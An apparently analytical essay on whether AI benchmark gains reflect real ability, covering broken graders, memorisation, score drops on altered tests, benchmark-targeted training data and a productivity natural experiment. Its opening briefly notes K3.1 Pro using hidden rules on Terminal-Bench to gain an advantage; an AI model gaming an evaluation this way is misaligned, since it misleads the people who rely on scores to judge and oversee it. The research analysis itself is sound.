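The two faults can also combine. If a test requires a detail that the task never mentions, a capable model that hasn't seen the test will usually fail, while one that has memorized the original fix can pass. High scores on such a benchmark may reflect memory more than programming skill. K3.1 Pro's use of hidden rules on Terminal-Bench illustrates how a model could gain this advantage.

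### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

Moving to a newer benchmark didn't solve the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another popular coding benchmark, were broken. AI agents reviewed the tasks under human supervision, and people also annotated them.

Datacurve also audited SWE-bench Pro's automatic graders and reported 25% false negatives and 8% false positives. Datacurve has a reason to criticise the benchmark, since it publishes DeepSWE, which it presents as a better alternative, and OpenAI's models compete on these tests. But both audits found serious errors in the benchmark.

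If Datacurve's figures mean that the graders reject 25% of correct solutions and accept 8% of incorrect ones, the expected score is:

reported score = 0.75 × true success rate + 0.08 × (1 − true success rate)

A system that really solves 40% of the tasks would then score 35%, and one that solves 80% would score 62%, so a real gain of 40 points would appear as 27. A system that solved every task would score only 75%, so people might mistake the test's limit for a stall in progress.

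Tests that accept incorrect solutions inflate scores, and human reviewers have found cases of this on SWE-bench Verified. METR had four maintainers of the original projects review 296 contributions from AI models. They rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Many rejections were about code quality, which the benchmark doesn't try to measure. But "a meaningful chunk" were for basic functional errors, so the model had not fixed the problem even though the tests passed. New tasks with equally weak tests would not expose this inflation.

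### When the new test is simply harder

Some claims of inflated scores come from comparing tests of very different difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE. VentureBeat took this as a sign that some mid-tier models had been scoring higher than they should on easier benchmarks.

Task length could explain the drop just as well. Datacurve says solutions average 668 lines of code on DeepSWE and about 120 on SWE-bench Pro. If a model has a 39% chance of getting 120 lines right and its chance of an error per line stays the same, it has only a 0.5% chance of getting 668 lines right. On 113 tasks, it would be expected to solve about half a task. Assuming a constant error rate is crude, since the tasks differ in much more than length, but under that assumption one should expect a score of zero even if the model was not fitted to SWE-bench Pro.

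Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports a similar drop between two versions of a coding benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on version 1.1 and 42.8% on version 2.0, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. Cognition deliberately made version 2.0 harder, with solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and stricter grading standards.

SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, while Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6% and moved ahead. Greater difficulty alone would normally leave their order the same. SWE-2 might have been more closely fitted to tasks like those in the first version, or it might be worse at large changes. Testing both models on new tasks as small as the old ones would distinguish these explanations.

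Private tests without a matching public set have a related problem. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the data company Snowflake, uses 65 tasks made from changes to the company's own code. Claude Opus 5 solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts with Snowflake's best agent software. On Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which has ten tasks from other companies' private code, the best model succeeded 38.8% of the time.

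The first result suggests that current models have programming ability that doesn't depend on having seen the tasks. The second doesn't show that their public scores are inflated, because its tasks may be much harder than the public ones. Neither result measures how much a model's score on a public benchmark would fall if someone replaced the tasks with new ones of equal difficulty.

### How much of a typical gain could be inflation

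Scores on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified rose 43 to 49 points from their levels near release. The drops on fresh tests were measured for other benchmarks, so comparing them with these gains gives only a rough idea of how much of the gains could be inflation.

| Fresh or altered test | Models | Drop (points) | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet images, 2019 | Image classifiers | 11 to 14 | New images were probably harder |
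| GSM1k, 2024 | Language models | Up to 8, little for many leading models | Covers only school maths |
| New TruthfulQA questions, 2024 | Language models | Up to 16 | Difficulty may differ by several points |
| MaxxBench tasks, 2026 | Two coding agents | 13 to 16 | Changes may make tasks harder |

On a benchmark that rose by 48 points, 8 points of inflation would be a sixth of the gain and 16 points would be a third. The best estimate of the inflated share is close to zero for the image classifiers, since the newer models kept their whole lead on the new images. The share is also small for leading language models on school maths in 2024. It is largest for weaker models, for questions whose answers a model has to know in advance, and possibly for some of the latest coding agents.

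The type of model, the subject and the method all changed along with the date, so we can't conclude from these results that inflation has grown since 2019. The figures for late 2026 also come from two Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, and the evidence on closed models from the same period is more limited. Epoch AI found that open models lag further behind on private benchmarks, which could mean that their scores are more inflated, but there are other possible explanations.

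DeepSWE allows a more direct estimate for one developer, Moonshot. Its Kimi K2.6 scored 24% when the benchmark came out, according to VentureBeat. K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, which are 60 and 44 points above K2.6's score. If the alterations didn't make the tasks harder, about a quarter of the gain on the original tasks was inflation, or a third if measured in log-odds. These shares are approximate because K2.6's score is for all 113 tasks and may come from different agent software.

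If general progress raises log-odds by about 2.8 a year, as Ho and colleagues' later growth rate implies for a slope of 4, the two models' drops on the altered tasks equal about three to four months of progress. A drop of that size is enough to mislead someone comparing two rival models released in the same season, but it could explain only a small part of a two-year climb.

The gain that remains after removing inflation is real improvement, but the release may not have caused it. GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE when the benchmark came out, slightly more than K3.1 Pro later scored on the altered tasks. So OpenAI had reached about that level without DeepSWE as a public target, and Moonshot might have done the same a few months later. We can't credit the release with any of the 44 points without knowing how K3.1 Pro would have scored if Datacurve had never published the benchmark.

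## Whether targeted gains spread to other abilities and to real work

A gain on a benchmark can carry over to new questions of the same kind but be of little use for anything else. If most targeted gains are like this, releasing a benchmark can speed up progress on its tasks without speeding up AI progress as a whole.

### Training text chosen to match a benchmark

Developers often choose pretraining text partly by the benchmark scores it leads to. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests the effect of openly targeting benchmarks, using a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR).

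The researchers used a small language model to turn a benchmark's training examples and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that similar texts got similar numbers. For each benchmark example, they ranked the documents by similarity. They scored each document by its best rank for any example, so a document very close to one example scored higher than a document moderately close to many. They then trained a fast classifier to recognise the top 10% of these documents, ran it on the whole collection, and kept the highest-scoring tenth of the text.

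They did this for ten standard benchmarks at once. To reach a given average score, the resulting models needed about half as much computing power as models trained with DCLM-Baseline, a leading filter, and about a fifth as much as models trained on unfiltered text.

Memorisation doesn't explain these gains. The researchers matched documents only to training examples, and in their main collection they removed passages that overlapped with test questions. Leaving those passages in changed the average by only 0.2 points.

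They also targeted each benchmark separately. The table shows some results for a model with about 7 billion parameters. WinoGrande tests common sense, Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, ARC-Easy has grade-school science questions, and MMLU has college-level questions.

| Benchmark targeted | WinoGrande | Lambada | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
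| WinoGrande | 72.2 | 75.7 | 69.2 | 27.7 | 54.6 |
| Lambada | 70.6 | 75.5 | 63.7 | 26.2 | 52.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 66.4 | 63.2 | 81.1 | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| MMLU | 69.7 | 59.2 | 78.6 | 53.0 | 56.9 |
| All ten | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.7 | 48.9 | 62.3 |

Some gains spread to related tests. The model trained on text matched to WinoGrande scored highest on Lambada, slightly above the model trained on text matched to Lambada itself. But the WinoGrande-matched model got only 27.7% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. The amount of training was fixed, so choosing more text that resembled WinoGrande presumably left less room for text that teaches facts.

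Without filtering, the model averaged 56.0 across the ten benchmarks. Targeting a single benchmark lowered this average in five of the ten cases, so it was about as likely to make the model worse overall as better.

### Aiming at many benchmarks

The researchers next matched the text to 39 other benchmarks and trained models on ten times as much text as before.

| Training text | Average on the ten | Average on the 39 |
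|---|---|---|
| Matched to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Matched to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

A model trained on unfiltered text averaged 63.3 on the ten tests. Matching the text to the 39 raised this average by 1.7 points, and matching it to the ten raised it by 3.2. About half of the larger gain therefore didn't require targeting the ten tests. With training text from a second web collection, the gains were 1.7 and 2.6 points.

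The improvement over DCLM-Baseline was much smaller, at 0.2 points. But benchmark feedback also shaped DCLM-Baseline, since its developers tried different example texts and compared the resulting scores.

The extra 1.5 points from aiming directly at the ten benchmarks are harder to classify. The model that gained them did worst of the three on the 39 other benchmarks. If people use the ten to measure general language ability, the extra points are a form of fitting, because they disappear on other tests of that ability. If each benchmark is meant to measure only its own skill, the points may be real gains that left the model weaker at other skills. Some of the points could also come from learning the style of the questions, as with training on the test task.

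When the researchers increased the number of targeted benchmarks from one to five, the average score on the ten untargeted ones didn't improve, but it rose reliably as they added more. This suggests that releasing one more benchmark could do little for general ability, even if developers benefit a lot from having dozens of public benchmarks.

These results may not carry over to the largest models. The researchers found that bigger training runs do better with lighter filtering, roughly according to this formula:

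percentage of text to keep = 0.00004 × C^0.25

Here C is the number of operations used in training. The formula gives 4% at 10²⁰ operations and 22% at 10²³. At 10²⁵, well beyond the range tested in the study, it would give about 71%. A filter that keeps most of the text probably can't specialise a model much. But developers can also target benchmarks in later stages of training, which the study didn't cover.

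### Coding models trained for SWE-bench

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven public models that other developers had further trained on SWE-bench-style records of AI agents resolving issues in software projects.

The researchers wrote new tests based on Django, a Python web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If training for SWE-bench improves coding in general, it should at least help with other tasks in the same code. In one test, the model writes the body of a method (a named block of code) from its description. In another, it completes a half-written method. In the third, it repairs the one broken method in a file, using the file and the resulting error report. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

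The table shows how many points each model gained or lost compared with the model it was built from. The SWE-bench figures come from the developers' own reports.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
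| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, but 18 of the 28 changes on the other tests were losses. The largest losses came from OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B, which sometimes failed to follow the instructions. The other models had nine gains and eleven losses, so the training seems to have had little overall effect on the other tasks.

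Writing methods may be an exception, since six of the seven models improved at it. But four of those six shared a base model, so one unusually low score for that base model would make all four look better. Each model had only one attempt at each of 359 tasks, and changes of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also trained two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on each Django task separately. All six resulting versions improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. They had not seen the methods in the test, so the gains came from more than memorisation. But on the other tasks and LiveCodeBench, scores rose in only five cases and fell in 13.

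Shibaev and colleagues conclude that better SWE-bench scores are not enough to support claims about general coding ability. This seems right for the models they tested. But the Django tests gave each model the relevant file and a single attempt, without agent software. SWE-bench also rewards finding the right file and using tools, and a model could have become much better at those skills without doing better on the Django tests. The training may therefore have taught a broader skill than the results suggest, though not one that helped with the Django tasks.

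Developers of leading models also train them on many subjects and kinds of task, not mainly on SWE-bench-style records. Shibaev and colleagues accept that successive generations of these models have improved at many coding tasks. Their study is better evidence about small models adapted for one benchmark than about SWE-bench's effect on the field.

### What correlated scores can show

The strong correlations between benchmark scores may look like evidence that targeted gains spread. Factor analysis is the standard way to study such correlations. If students who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry and physics, a researcher could explain this by assuming that each student has one unobserved number, called a "factor", that affects all three marks. A second factor may be needed if students who are good at algebra and geometry are often poor at history and French.

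Each test has a "loading" on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are related. Squaring a factor's loadings and adding them up gives its contribution to the variance that the tests have in common. Its share is:

share of common variance = factor's sum of squared loadings / total for all factors

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this method to a leaderboard from July 2026. The main analysis used 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, counting a model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. With three factors, the sums of squared loadings were 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor made up 74.5% of their total (7.79 / 10.45).

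A shared upward trend can produce a large first factor even if no single general ability produced all the scores. Suppose that developers release equal numbers of models in each of three years, and that average scores on coding and translation both rise by 10 points a year. Within each year, scores on each skill have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. Across all three years, the correlation is still about 0.73, because newer models are better at both. Separate teams could have produced the two improvements without either skill helping the other.

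To adjust for this, Zhu fitted a straight line of score against release date for each benchmark and repeated the factor analysis on what was left over. This would remove the correlation in the invented example. On the real leaderboard, it reduced the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, which suggests that release dates explain part of the apparent general factor but leave much of it unexplained.

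The size of the drop is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. Counting each model only once gave a larger drop of 24.1 points. The share also depends on extracting three factors. Zhu's planned rule for choosing the number of factors selected only one, both before and after the adjustment, and a single factor's share is always 100%.

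Adjusting for date can also remove real general progress. If a new training method improves every skill, the improvement will look like a trend over time. The factor that remains, like the one Shi and colleagues found, could come partly from differences in size or cost between models. So the adjusted share isn't an estimate of how much a gain on one benchmark spreads to the others.

### Predicting one score from others

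Another way to study these correlations is to hide a score and try to predict it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 published scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks, or 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. In groups of models that all had scores on the same benchmarks, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in scores.

The researchers' method predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. For 27 newer models, it used only data from before each model's release plus five of the model's own scores, and it predicted the rest with a median error of 4.8 points.

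If developers often made large, isolated gains on single benchmarks, these predictions should be less accurate. But many models could still have gained several points from work on a particular test, because half of the errors were larger than 4.6 points. The method could also miss gains that all models share, as could Ho and colleagues' comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a benchmark may still be needed even if its scores can be predicted from those of other benchmarks, partly because benchmark results influence what developers try to improve. A benchmark could have influenced developers in this way for years before its scores became easy to predict.

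Scores on other benchmarks also correlate with scores on those that resemble paid work. Four of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's study are "economic" ones, including GDPval, which uses professional tasks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in these four. Three factors explained 81%, although the simple average did better with a different type of prediction model. These correlations make it less likely that academic benchmarks measure only the ability to take exams, but the economic benchmarks are still tests and may miss a lot of what people do at work.

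### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Benchmark scores might rise without helping people get more done. This is hard to check by comparing users of different models, because skilled developers may adopt new models first and people may give the strongest model their hardest tasks.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used a natural experiment to avoid some of these problems. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, a US export control directive forced the company to suspend it, and access returned on 1 July. During the suspension, the best Claude model available was Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

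The study followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. The main outcome was the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged, or accepted into the project, within seven days.

Hua fitted a difference-in-differences equation:

Y = α + γ + β0P0 + β1P1 + β3P3 + ε

Y is 1 if a pull request was merged within seven days and 0 otherwise. α allows for differences between developers, γ for differences between days, and ε for everything else. P0, P1 and P3 mark pull requests by Fable 5 users from before the release, the first three days of access, and after access returned. The suspension period is the baseline, so the estimated effect of access is (β1 + β3) / 2.

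The effect was +1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers switched almost entirely to other models during the suspension. Fable 5 was named in 82.3% of their pull requests before the suspension, 0.9% during it, and only 26.9% after access returned. If access affected only the pull requests that used the model, the effect on those would be about +2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

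The study also looked at developers who switched to newer Claude models at five other upgrades in 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), even though the new models scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro wherever Anthropic had reported scores for both the old and new models. This estimate is more precise, but the developers chose when to switch, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

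Hua concludes that gains on coding benchmarks didn't lead to more finished work. The data are evidence against a large rise in the merge rate, but Hua's broader claim is less certain for several reasons.

During the suspension, the Fable 5 users still merged 91.8% of their pull requests within a week, including those that didn't name a model. That left about 8% whose outcome a better model could have changed. If the pull requests in the main analysis were similar, an effect of 4.3 percentage points, the top of the interval, would mean that Fable 5 roughly halved the share left unmerged.

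Merging is also a weak test of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The developers evidently thought the work was finished, but if they would have accepted worse code too, better code would not raise the merge rate. A separate check on automated tests found no clear improvement after the upgrades.

The comparison between the groups is also uncertain. β0 compares two periods without Fable 5, so it should be near zero if nothing else affected the groups differently. It was −2.6 points, with an interval that includes zero, but a bias of that size would be larger than the estimated effect. The main analysis covers only about 7% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests during the suspension, because most lacked the line that identifies Claude's work.

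### Why better models might not increase output

A model can get much better at hard tasks without raising its overall success rate much, if most of the tasks it is given are easy. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks that a developer gives an agent, both the old and new models can do 90. Of the other ten, the old model can do three and the new one six. Success on the hard tasks has doubled, but total success has risen only from 93% to 96%. The suspension study could easily miss an effect of that size.

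Hua suggests a similar main explanation, that developers tend to give agents simple, clearly described tasks, which the older models could already do. Descriptions of the pull requests showed no sign that people gave the newer models harder work. But the upgrade comparison covers only the first week after each release, and developers may need longer to learn what a new model can do.

Other parts of the job could also limit output. If a developer spends most of the day deciding what to build and talking to colleagues, faster or more reliable coding will have only a small effect on how many changes the project accepts. Weekly merged pull requests per developer rose by 2.4% after the upgrades, relative to developers who didn't switch, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. A gain of several percent would be valuable across a large company, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish such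 a gain from no change.

The benefit might instead be saved time. Hua cites an experiment in which each year of model progress cut the time people needed for assigned consulting, data analysis and management tasks by about 8%. The GitHub records show how long a pull request waited before someone merged it, but not how long the developer worked on it, so a developer who did the same work in less time would look no more productive.

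Some of Fable 5's lead on SWE-Bench Pro may have come from fitting to the benchmark, which would not help developers with their own code. That could explain part of the null result, but so could a real gain on tasks that developers rarely delegate. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could randomly assign the two models to unpublished tasks that the older one often fails, then have independent reviewers judge the code and record how long each task took.
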